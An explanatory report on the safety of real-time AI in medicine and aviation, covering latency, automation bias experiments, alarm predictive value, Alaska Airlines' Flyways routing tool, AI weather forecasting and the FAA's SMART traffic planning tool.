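# Real-time AI on large data streams in medicine and aviation, and its safety

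## What real-time AI does with data, and the terms needed to judge it

Real-time artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in measurements as they arrive and turns them into a prediction, a recommendation or an action while the event being measured is still under way. Hospitals use it on heart traces, blood pressure and live video from inside the body, and aviation uses it on radar tracks, weather reports and flight plans. Both sectors have used automation for decades, including autopilots and bedside monitors with alarm limits. In those older monitors, an engineer wrote down the limit at which the alarm sounded. With machine learning, the engineer instead fits a mathematical model to a large collection of past cases, and the output may depend on hundreds of inputs in a way that nobody specified.

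A data stream is a series of measurements that arrive continuously. US regulation of medical software distinguishes a stream from a single measurement. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of medical software, treats one glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses such a pattern for a medical purpose remains a medical device under FDA oversight. Airlines combine several streams in tools that help plan flights but do not fly the aircraft. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, dispatchers (the staff who plan and follow flights from the ground) use tools that weigh weather, winds, fuel and traffic together and look for other routes when conditions change in flight.

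### From sensor to decision

During an operation, a thin tube can connect an artery at the patient's wrist to a transducer, which turns blood pressure into an electrical signal many times a second. The delay is negligible, but the error may not be. A transducer that hangs too low relative to the heart reads too high for the whole operation, and an air bubble in the tube distorts the waveform. Other sensors are slower. A rotating radar antenna gives an aircraft's position once per turn, so the position can be several seconds old before any software processes it.

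The software then cleans the data by discarding the spikes that appear when a nurse flushes the tube, filling short gaps and averaging over many heartbeats. Averaging adds delay, since a mean over the last 20 seconds roughly describes the patient's state ten seconds ago. Heavier filtering lets fewer false spikes through but can hide a real collapse, so designers have to trade delay against error.

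The software then lines up the pressure with heart rate, ventilator settings, drug doses and laboratory results. The device clocks may differ, a nurse may enter a dose five minutes after giving it, and a laboratory value may be an hour old. The software either waits for the slowest stream or uses a stale value, and a risk score based on stale values looks the same as one based on fresh values. FDA therefore recommends that decision software identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs in its output if its makers want to keep it outside device regulation.

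Prediction is often the quickest step, taking a fraction of a second. Even with perfect data, a model can be wrong if the patient does not resemble the patients it was trained on. Designers choose how the score then reaches a person. Some alarms sound only after the score has stayed above a threshold for a set time, which prevents brief false alarms but delays true ones by the same amount. If the score only appears on a screen, there is a further delay until someone looks at it, which engineers cannot measure in advance.

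Latency is the delay between an event in the world and the system's output about it. It does not include the time the anaesthetist then takes to make a decision and prepare a drug, or the time the drug takes to work.

"Real time" describes running the model this way and seldom means that the model learns during use. Developers usually train the model on recorded data, freeze it and then install it, so the data it processes in use does not change it. There are exceptions. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, says that surgical AI often learns and adapts over time. For such products, FDA offers a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out in advance which modifications it will make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. This plan suits periodic, tested revisions far better than software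 that changes itself during an operation.

A frozen model is vulnerable to distribution shift, which is any change that makes live data differ from the data developers used to train or test the model. This can happen when a hospital buys new monitors or starts to admit older patients. Guzman and colleagues also list changes in clinical workflow among the causes. The predictions get worse without any broken part or error message, so someone has to be measuring them to notice.

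### The time left for checking

Decision support is software that predicts or recommends while a person decides and acts. Automatic action is software that acts without waiting for anyone's approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts aviation AI along much the same line. In the scheme that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators, AI at Level 1 assists a person with information or decisions. At Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 people intervene little or not at all in real time. (Level 0 covers analysis with no link to a decision.)

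In either arrangement a person may have an override, the power to reject or reverse what the system advises or does. How much protection that gives depends on a subtraction:

time for checking = warning time − latency − time needed to act

Suppose the first signs of a dangerous pressure drop appear in the data ten minutes before harm. The alarm sounds two minutes later, and treatment takes five minutes to prepare and work, so the anaesthetist has three minutes to decide whether the alarm is right. If the signs appeared only six minutes before harm, with the same delays, treatment would work a minute too late even if the anaesthetist acted on the alarm immediately. When there is no time to check an alarm, decision support differs little in practice from automatic action, because the person can only comply or refuse blindly.

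FDA similarly does not count software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as software whose advice a clinician can independently review, because the clinician is unlikely to have the time. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if the estimate is based on clinical characteristics and published evidence and a clinician reviews it. But FDA keeps full oversight of software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements so that staff can step up care at once. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

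Surgery adds the risk of irreversible harm. Guzman and colleagues point out that if software wrongly guides a surgeon to cut the bile duct, the harm is immediate, whereas a wrong diagnostic suggestion leaves some chance of catching the mistake.

An override also needs a fallback, which is the equipment, procedure or human skill that takes over when the system fails or someone switches it off. Human skill fades without practice. In an experiment reported by Inside Science, a researcher named Casner and his team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures, such as a faulty altimeter. The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but much worse at working out what it was. Casner's team recommended more practice, in flight or in simulators.

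### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

People may not check a machine's output even when they have minutes to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it in airline cockpits as using automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

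Skitka's *Automation* reports a NASA-funded experiment that measured both. In a simulated flying task, 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button at each waypoint on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them.

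Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. People gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid on the 88 events where it worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it did not. At those rates, the aid would no longer improve the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming that people went on trusting it as much. But the score counts all button presses equally, so if the rare events where the aid fails are the dangerous ones, it can raise the average score and lower safety at the same time.

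Professional pilots can also follow an AI recommendation without considering what it leaves out. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator study in which 32 pilots chose a diversion airport on three flights. On the last flight, Hamburg had closed and the tool recommended nearby Hanover. The tool did not account for traffic, and every other flight bound for Hamburg was likely to divert to Hanover too. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool ignored anything absent from its table. Of the eight pilots whose tool came on only in the emergency and then recommended airports, six chose Hanover without considering traffic. One of the eight who had the same data and no AI did so. Four of eight did so with a version that gave no recommendations and only highlighted possible problems at each airport, before and during the emergency. Three of eight did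 so when they saw the highlights in normal flight and got recommendations in the emergency.

Groups of eight are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the sixfold difference runs from 0.92 to 39. The tool was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a machine-learning model, though this hardly matters for how people treat advice. More strikingly, the pilots who overlooked the traffic had time to think of it, because the Hamburg closure was the only scenario without time pressure. In the urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack, many pilots checked only the first airport on the list.

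The medical evidence agrees, though the size of the effect varies widely. The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An error rate of 30% straight after a perfect run makes this a harsh test, so these results should not be applied to ordinary practice.

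Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much milder effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. This is in line with the 6% to 11% they cite from earlier work in other medical fields. Setting a time limit for half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Earlier findings conflict on whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure.

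These findings may apply less to experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four studies without evidence of bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. This is a good reason to discount the more alarming laboratory results, but not the results for the Hanover pilots or the radiologists, who were experts on realistic tasks.

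Asking people whether they trust a system also does not show whether they will follow its wrong advice. Skitka's students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, but still obeyed its wrong instructions. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The effort of disagreeing seems to matter too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

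### What an alarm is worth

Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect on people. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 healthy patients, it produces 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, and misses 10 ill patients. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

A test that is right about 80% of the ill and 90% of the healthy is therefore wrong in seven alerts out of ten. The reason is that healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1. In general, with s for the share of ill patients caught, f for the share of healthy patients flagged and p for the share of all patients who are ill,

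positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Test catches every ill patient | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Test flags 2% of healthy patients, not 10% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 patients are ill, not 50 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

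Reducing false flags greatly raises a test's positive predictive value, while perfect detection barely changes it. The same test has a much lower positive predictive value in a ward where the illness is rare, so a figure from one hospital is a poor guide to how the test will perform at another.

Live monitoring makes this harder, because the software may test each patient repeatedly. If it checks a healthy patient every hour with a 1% chance of a false alert each time, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a day is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%. Real readings an hour apart are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but repeated checks still raise the chance of a false alert. Staff who answer many false alerts start ignoring alerts, which is called alert fatigue. Sepsis alerts in hospitals are a familiar source of it. A clinician who has learned from experience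 to ignore an alarm that is wrong 70% of the time will also miss some of the 40 patients whom the test correctly flagged.

Some systems show a probability instead of an alarm, which leaves the judgement to the person. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events occur. Among patients given a 30% risk, for example, about 30 in 100 should have the event. A model can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every risk. Zhang and colleagues note that good calibration is often hard to achieve and that models can be wrong with high confidence.

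### How much a clean test record proves

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EASA ties its definition to the domain the developer has declared, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Such limits are usually called the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which developers have designed a system and shown it to work, such as certain patients, cameras, altitudes or weather. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) puts the operational design domain near the centre of EASA's planned approach, because the older method of checking software against written requirements does not suit a model whose behaviour comes from data.

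Part of the evidence is testing, and developers like to report tests without a single failure. There is a simple formula for what such a record proves. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in each trial. The chance of n independent trials without failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

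For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100 the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Aviation's numerical safety targets for the worst failures are even stricter.

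The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and both assumptions are easy to break. Ten thousand video frames from one operation all come from the same patient, surgeon and camera, so they are much closer to one trial than to ten thousand. A thousand flights in clear weather give no bound on failures in a thunderstorm. If the developer retrains the model afterwards, the failure-free record applies only to the old version.

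## Rerouting flights around weather at Alaska Airlines

Airline dispatchers have more time to check a computer's advice than surgeons or air traffic controllers do. They usually choose a route about two hours before takeoff and can still change it during the flight. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes this work at Alaska Airlines, which operates roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day. Its dispatchers work in one large room near the Seattle-Tacoma airport, and since 2021 they have used Flyways AI, a program that predicts weather and traffic and suggests better routes. The startup that makes it, Air Space Intelligence, now also works with Delta and United.

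### How dispatcher and captain share the decision

A dispatcher must authorise every US airline flight before it starts. eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* (2026), part of the federal aviation regulations, requires the dispatcher to know the reported and forecast weather along the whole route before authorising a flight. The dispatcher then chooses the route and the fuel load. On a domestic flight, the aircraft must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to the most distant alternate airport on the plan, and fly for another 45 minutes.

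The forecast affects this fuel load. The dispatcher can leave out the alternate airport if the forecast shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles at the destination from an hour before arrival to an hour after. If that forecast is too optimistic, the aircraft arrives in bad weather with less fuel than it would have carried with an alternate.

eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* (2026) makes the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning the flight, delaying it and releasing it. After takeoff their roles differ. The captain commands the aircraft, while the dispatcher follows the flight and must pass on any new information about thunderstorms, turbulence or wind shear that could affect its safety. If either of them thinks the flight cannot safely reach its destination, the captain may not continue towards it, unless the captain believes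 that every other option is more dangerous. Continuing then counts as an emergency.

The captain makes the final decision in such a disagreement. In a letter interpreting the rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2010) confirmed that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's decision, and may declare one only when unable to reach the captain.

Changing the route in flight also involves an air traffic controller. The captain or the dispatcher proposes the change, and they check that there is still enough fuel and that the alternate airport will be usable. The captain then asks the controller for clearance. Keeping aircraft apart takes priority over helping them avoid weather, and the controller may have to consult the controllers of neighbouring airspace before answering. A captain who cannot wait for an answer can use emergency authority to turn immediately.

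Commercial pressure can distort these decisions. FAA guidance for airlines cites a National Transportation Safety Board recommendation that airlines not suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. The board made the recommendation after Alaska Airlines Flight 261 had a mechanical failure and crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A program that shows how many minutes a route would save adds to the pressure, even if its suggestions are sound.

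### From traffic data to a suggested route

Before Flyways, a dispatcher at Alaska planned about 20 flights per shift by switching between websites, some of which gave information only as strings of code. According to Kwon, a science journalist writing in Aerospace America, one manager counted about 19 open tabs. Building a new route by hand took 30 to 40 minutes, so dispatchers mostly picked from a short list of ready-made routes. They might use "Seattle to Boston Route 1" in a strong westerly wind and Route 3 in a southerly wind.

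Flyways uses the same information, including winds, storms, turbulence, closed airspace and traffic volume. It also uses the flight plans of all other aircraft, which a dispatcher could look up but could never combine by hand. Alaska Business' *Alaska Airlines Partners with Airspace Intelligence to Optimize Air Traffic Flow* (2021) says the program scans all scheduled and active flights across the United States.

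Flyways uses these data to predict where each aircraft will be and which parts of the sky will be crowded, and can do so eight hours or more ahead. It also predicts how storms will grow, move or fade. *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021) describes several machine-learning modules behind these predictions. Flyways' developers trained some of them on historical records and others by trial and error in a simulator.

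The program then searches for routes between the fixed navigation points that aircraft follow, and can build a new one in seconds. It plans for the whole fleet, since two flights that each take the shortest path may reach the same airport at the same minute. Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* gives the example of a flight from Seattle to New York with a storm over Minnesota. Before departure, Flyways suggests a path around the storm that ends in the approach lane where it predicts the least traffic.

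The dispatcher receives the suggestion as an alert, perhaps with a note that it would save seven minutes, and accepts or refuses it. Accepting it means copying the route into the airline's existing planning system, which the FAA has already approved. In Skift's *Alaska Airlines Taps New Flight Planning Software to Avoid Costly Delays* (2021), Pasha Saleh, who led the project at Alaska, said that because of this arrangement the airline did not need a new regulatory approval. The arrangement also lets dispatchers who keep in practice go on planning flights by hand if the suggestions stop.

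A dispatcher who rejects a suggestion has to give a reason, such as the weather or a route too close to restricted airspace. The developers use these reasons to improve the model but filter some out, because a program that copied every human preference would suggest only familiar routes.

Dispatchers' refusals are hard to use as training data. Kahn describes a route that leads straight towards a dangerous storm because Flyways predicts that the storm will fade before the aircraft arrives. If the dispatcher refuses the route, the developers can still check on radar whether the storm faded. It is harder to tell whether the route would have been faster, because nobody flew it and the traffic on it would have been different if someone had. Even if the storm did fade, that does not prove the dispatcher wrong, since it is sensible to refuse a route with a 30% chance of meeting a dangerous storm.

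### What the savings figures leave out

Alaska tested Flyways for six months from mid-2020. The program found a saving for 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights got one recommendation, about one flight in five changed its route. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* reports that the acceptance rate stayed about the same in routine use, but Saleh put it at about half in Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*.

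Dispatchers accepted one in three of the program's suggestions, so they were apparently not approving everything it showed them. The rate does not show whether they refused the right ones. Some refusals had nothing to do with safety, because dispatchers knew that the FAA prefers certain routes and might reject others. Alaska expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the program, but a higher rate alone would not show whether the suggestions had improved or dispatchers had stopped checking them.

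The airline has published several estimates of what it saved. The later ones come from Kwon's article, from Rose's and from an announcement in which Alaska Airlines renewed its contract after four years of use:

| Period | Flights with a saving found | Time saved | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial from mid-2020 | 64% | 5.3 minutes per flight | 480,000 gallons |
| January to September 2022 | not given | 2.7 minutes per flight | about 717,000 gallons (worked out from the CO2 figure) |
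| The year before the contract renewal | 55% (average over four years) | not given | 1.2 million gallons |
| 2026 claim | not given | "tens of thousands of hours" | roughly 1 million gallons a year |

The time and fuel figures for 2026 are inconsistent. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons is enough for about 1,250 hours of flying. Saving even 20,000 hours a year should save about 16 million gallons. The hours may be a total since 2021, but saving a million gallons a year for five years would still account for only about 6,250 hours.

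The average time saved per flight probably covers only the flights that dispatchers rerouted. At 800 gallons an hour, 5.3 minutes of flying uses about 71 gallons, so the 480,000 gallons saved in the trial correspond to about 6,800 flights, or 37 a day. The same calculation for 2022 gives 73 flights a day. The airline may have reached "tens of thousands" of hours by multiplying 2.7 minutes by all 1,500 daily flights, which gives about 24,600 hours a year, but the fuel figures do not support that total.

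The fuel savings are plausible but small. Before the pandemic Alaska burned 750 million gallons a year, so a million gallons is about 0.13% of its fuel. Jayant Mukhopadhaya, an aviation researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation, told Kwon that the reduction was about what he would expect and "not a huge reduction in fuel burn". The airline claims larger savings, of 3% to 5%, on flights over four hours.

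All these estimates come from Alaska or its supplier, and both gain from a good result. They also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on the route the dispatcher first planned to use, which nobody flew. If the airline took that estimate from the program's own predictions, the estimated savings are probably too high, because a search through a thousand routes, each with a predicted time that may be a few minutes off, tends to pick one whose predicted time is too short.

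A better test would randomly choose which flights get suggestions and compare the actual flying time and fuel use of the two groups. It should include all flights, even those where the dispatcher rejected the suggestion. It should also count diversions, low-fuel landings and turbulence injuries, because time savings don't measure safety.

### How AI models forecast the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and moisture in each box, and uses the equations of physics to calculate how they change over the next few minutes. Repeating this step many times gives a forecast for days ahead, but requires a supercomputer.

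An AI weather model replaces the equations with a pattern learned from past weather. Its developers train it to take the state of the atmosphere at one time and predict the state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next starting point. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast afterwards is quick and needs little computing.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses both. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, which became operational on 25 February 2025. This version produces a single forecast, and its developers trained it to minimize the average squared error, which tends to blur storms. If 20 mm of rain is equally likely to fall on either Minnesota or Wisconsin, the forecast with the smallest expected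 squared error is 10 mm in both states, even though one will get 20 mm and the other none.

A set of forecasts avoids this problem. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). If 10 of the 51 put a storm on the route, the dispatcher can estimate the chance of a storm there at about 20%, provided the forecasts are well calibrated. ECMWF reports that this version beats physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% for some, including surface temperature, but it has a lower resolution. Resolution matters to airlines because a thunderstorm a few miles wide can block a route and still fall between the points of a global grid.

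The AI model still depends on the physics model for its starting data. When ECMWF changed the physics model, the soil moisture values passed to the AI model changed too, and the AI model began to forecast blobs of impossible rain far from any real weather system. Slides by ECMWF (2026) show these blobs, which staff called "rain pox". This was distribution shift in a live system, even though the new soil data may well have been better than the old. ECMWF released a corrected version on 27 August 2025, about six months after the model became operational.

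ECMWF caught the next such problem before it reached users. While preparing another update of the physics model, staff found that the AI ensemble did worse when it started from the new data. They retrained the AI model on test data from the new physics version and upgraded both models on 12 May 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) describes the new AI version, which also predicts ocean waves and more details of the land surface. ECMWF says it wants to combine AI with physics-based models and has no plan to replace them.

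The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with AI global models, which it also runs beside its physics model. Two World Area Forecast Centres, in London and Washington, supply airlines worldwide with forecasts of wind, turbulence, icing and storm cloud, traditionally based on physics models. In describing Flyways, Alaska lists weather and winds among the inputs but does not name the forecast models behind them, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one model's strengths and faults affect its routes.

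Learned models are particularly weak at forecasting record-breaking weather. ECMWF's ensemble learned mainly from weather between 1979 and 2017. A storm or heatwave stronger than any in those years has no close match in the training data, but the equations of physics still hold for it. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues compared leading AI models with ECMWF's physics model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics model made smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges, and the AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be.

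Those tests came before ECMWF's 2026 version and did not cover thunderstorms or turbulence. They still matter to a dispatcher because underestimating the danger to a flight near a severe storm is worse than overestimating it.

### Turbulence reports from aircraft

Turbulence is hard to forecast because the eddies that shake an aircraft are far smaller than the grid boxes of a global weather model. Forecasters can only predict where conditions favour it, so reports from aircraft already on the route are valuable. Federal rules require captains to report hazardous weather if they consider knowing about it essential to the safety of other flights. Under the FAA's *Section 6. Weather Information*, controllers relay these reports to other aircraft concerned and to weather staff.

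Pilot reports of the same turbulence can differ because air that may barely shake a large jet can throw a small one around. Pilots also avoid an altitude once someone has reported it as rough, so nobody is there to report whether it has become smooth. To get more consistent data, many airlines use onboard software that calculates the strength of the turbulence from the aircraft's own motion and wind measurements and transmits it automatically. The result describes the air itself, so it can be compared across aircraft of different sizes.

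Breeze Airways, a young US airline, uses a 24-hour turbulence forecast from The Weather Company that updates every 15 minutes. Urry (2025), who manages the airline's dispatchers, writes in *Breeze moves to AI-enhanced weather intelligence* that safety reports about turbulence fell from 0.81 to 0.62 per 1,000 flights in three months. There was no comparison group, and the fall may be due to chance. If Breeze had made 10,000 flights in each period, the number of reports would have fallen from about eight to six. Turbulence also varies with the season, so three months is too short to judge whether the forecast helped.

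Breeze used some of the improvement to have each dispatcher handle more flights, with the same staff. Urry says that this is safer because the information is better and arrives in time. The tool also sorts official notices about airports and airspace, which should reduce alert fatigue, since perhaps 15% of them matter to a given flight. But more flights per dispatcher leave less time to check each one. During Hurricane Milton, the airline also flew closer to the storm and returned to Orlando sooner than its competitors. Flying closer to danger can be reasonable with a better forecast, but the forecast has to be accurate enough to make up for the smaller margin.

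### When a detour is worth its cost

Suppose a line of storms may close the planned route. A detour costs 12 minutes for certain. Staying on the route costs nothing if it remains open and 45 minutes if it closes. With p for the chance that it closes, the expected delay from staying is 45p minutes. The two choices are equal when

45p = 12, so p = 12/45, or about 27%

The dispatcher should stay on the route if the chance is lower and take the detour if it is higher. Now suppose the forecast says 20% but the true chance is 35%:

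| Chance that the route closes | Expected delay from staying | Delay from the detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (forecast) | 9 minutes | 12 minutes | Stay, by 3 minutes |
| 27% (break-even) | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | Equal |
| 35% (true) | 15.75 minutes | 12 minutes | Detour, by 3.75 minutes |

The dispatcher stays and expects to save three minutes, but on average loses 3.75. Over 1,000 such flights, the loss is 62.5 hours. A forecast of 5% when the true chance is 20% would be an equally large error but would lose no time, because staying is the right choice at both probabilities. Forecast errors waste time only when the forecast and the true chance are on opposite sides of the break-even point.

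The airline can detect an error of this size from its own records. If the forecast is well calibrated, then in 100 cases where the forecast chance of closure was 20%, the route should close about 20 times and only rarely more than 28. Thirty-five closures would be strong evidence that the forecast is too low, provided the cases come from many different storms.

The break-even chance also depends on how much harm a delay does. If a 45-minute delay makes passengers miss connections and so does as much harm as 60 minutes of ordinary delay, the break-even chance falls to 20%. The calculation applies only when both routes are safe, because the dispatcher may not release a flight into danger to save time. A 45-minute delay is as long as the final fuel reserve, so a dispatcher who keeps the original route should load extra fuel for the delay.

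Often the dispatcher can also wait. Suppose the aircraft sets off on the direct route, and an hour later radar shows clearly whether the route will close. A detour at that point adds 18 minutes, compared with 12 for an early detour. If the true chance of closure is 35%, the expected delay from waiting is 0.35 × 18 = 6.3 minutes, about half that of the early detour. A dispatcher given a wrong forecast of 20% would still correctly choose to wait. A late decision therefore protects against bad forecasts, as long as the aircraft has enough fuel and a controller can clear the turn in time.

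Alaska at first used Flyways to plan flights before takeoff. In 2021 Saleh told Travel Weekly that the airline had not yet started using the tool's in-flight functions. The airline later said in PR Newswire's *Alaska Airlines Renews Partnership with Air Space Intelligence* that dispatchers use it both to plan flights and to follow them en route.

### When many airlines follow the same forecast

In 2021, before Delta and United had joined, Saleh told Skift that Alaska was getting an "outsized benefit" as the only user. He said its time savings might shrink once other airlines copied the technique, but he expected the fuel savings to last. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, told Kahn the same year that more users would improve the routes for everyone, just as more drivers improve a road navigation app.

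The benefit can disappear when several airlines send flights through the same gap in the weather. Suppose storms leave one gap that saves each flight ten minutes compared with the long way round, and that it can take 30 aircraft an hour. If one airline sends 12 flights through it in an hour, they all save ten minutes. If four airlines get the same forecast and send 12 each, 48 aircraft arrive at even intervals over the hour. The last one waits 36 minutes and the average wait is about 18, so on average the flights would have done better going the long way.

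Each airline chose reasonably if it assumed that the others would stay where they were. Flyways accounts for other aircraft, but it relies on their flight plans, which may change. Kahn reports that Alaska can now revise a route several times in the two hours before takeoff, whereas dispatchers used to decide once. If every airline does the same, each traffic prediction will go out of date more quickly. The airlines could even move back and forth between gaps, all leaving a crowded one for an empty one and then crowding that one too.

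A shared system could prevent this by dividing the flights between the routes. In the example, it would send 30 aircraft through the gap and 18 the long way round. That saves the most time overall, but somebody has to decide which airline's passengers get the slower route, and an airline has no reason to set up its own software to choose that route for its passengers. Controllers already limit how many aircraft may enter crowded airspace, and the FAA has now hired Air Space Intelligence to build a planning tool for the whole country.

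Sharing the system would not help if the forecast were wrong. When airlines use different forecasts, some will probably avoid a gap that is about to close. If they all trust the same one, 30 aircraft may find the gap closed within the same hour, and their captains will ask the same few controllers for new routes and head for the same alternate airports. The pilots who chose Hanover in the simulator study by Zhang, Feger and colleagues made the same mistake on a small scale. Each aircraft would have the fuel the law requires for its own diversion, but that fuel is calculated separately for each flight, and a queue at the alternate airport could use up the reserve.

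## The FAA's SMART tool for national air traffic

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is a shared planning tool that could spread flights across crowded routes for every airline at once. It predicts where traffic will exceed what airports and controllers can handle, and suggests changes to schedules and routes. Air Space Intelligence, the maker of Flyways, built it. The FAA began using SMART around Washington in September 2026 and extended it to the whole country seven weeks later, although lawmakers had asked for a pause until they could see how the agency had tested it.

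### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers must usually keep aircraft at cruising height at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two jets flying head-on, each at 450 knots, close a gap of five nautical miles in 20 seconds, so a controller who sees a conflict forming has very little time to act.

In traffic flow management, planners compare the number of aircraft expected to use an airport or a block of airspace with the number it can handle. If there are too many, they delay or reroute some of them, often hours ahead.

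Suppose an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour and airlines have scheduled 38 arrivals an hour. A storm then cuts the landing rate to 25 an hour between 4 pm and 6 pm. Of the 76 aircraft due in those two hours, only 50 can land, so 26 are still waiting at 6 pm. An aircraft arriving at 6 pm must wait 39 minutes, nearly as long as its 45-minute fuel reserve. After the storm, the queue shrinks by only two aircraft an hour, so it lasts until night, when fewer flights are scheduled.

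Planners prevent such queues by holding flights at their departure airports, where waiting is safe and uses little fuel. They can also send flights around a crowded area or require wider gaps between the aircraft entering it. The most restrictive measure is a ground stop, which keeps flights bound for an airport or region from taking off. According to an FAA guide, the agency's national command center orders ground stops together with the affected facilities and the industry.

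These decisions depend on forecasts because a flight from Los Angeles to Washington takes about five hours, and planners must decide whether to hold it before they know if the storm will arrive. If they hold flights and the storm misses the airport, they delay 26 flights unnecessarily, but if they hold none and the storm arrives, 26 aircraft end up circling.

Flow planners influence how many aircraft each controller has to keep apart, so their mistakes can affect safety even though they do not separate individual aircraft themselves.

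### From 200 data streams to a local manager

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The government technology site MeriTalk also lists airport capacity and air traffic control communications. SMART uses these data to forecast demand and look for places where it will exceed capacity.

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. In the European scheme described earlier, SMART would probably count as Level 1, AI that assists a person.

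For example, SMART might predict that 20 aircraft will be in a block of airspace at 5 pm, but the controllers on duty can handle only 15. A specialist in Washington could suggest moving five flights to a route farther south. The local manager might decline because military training will close part of that route.

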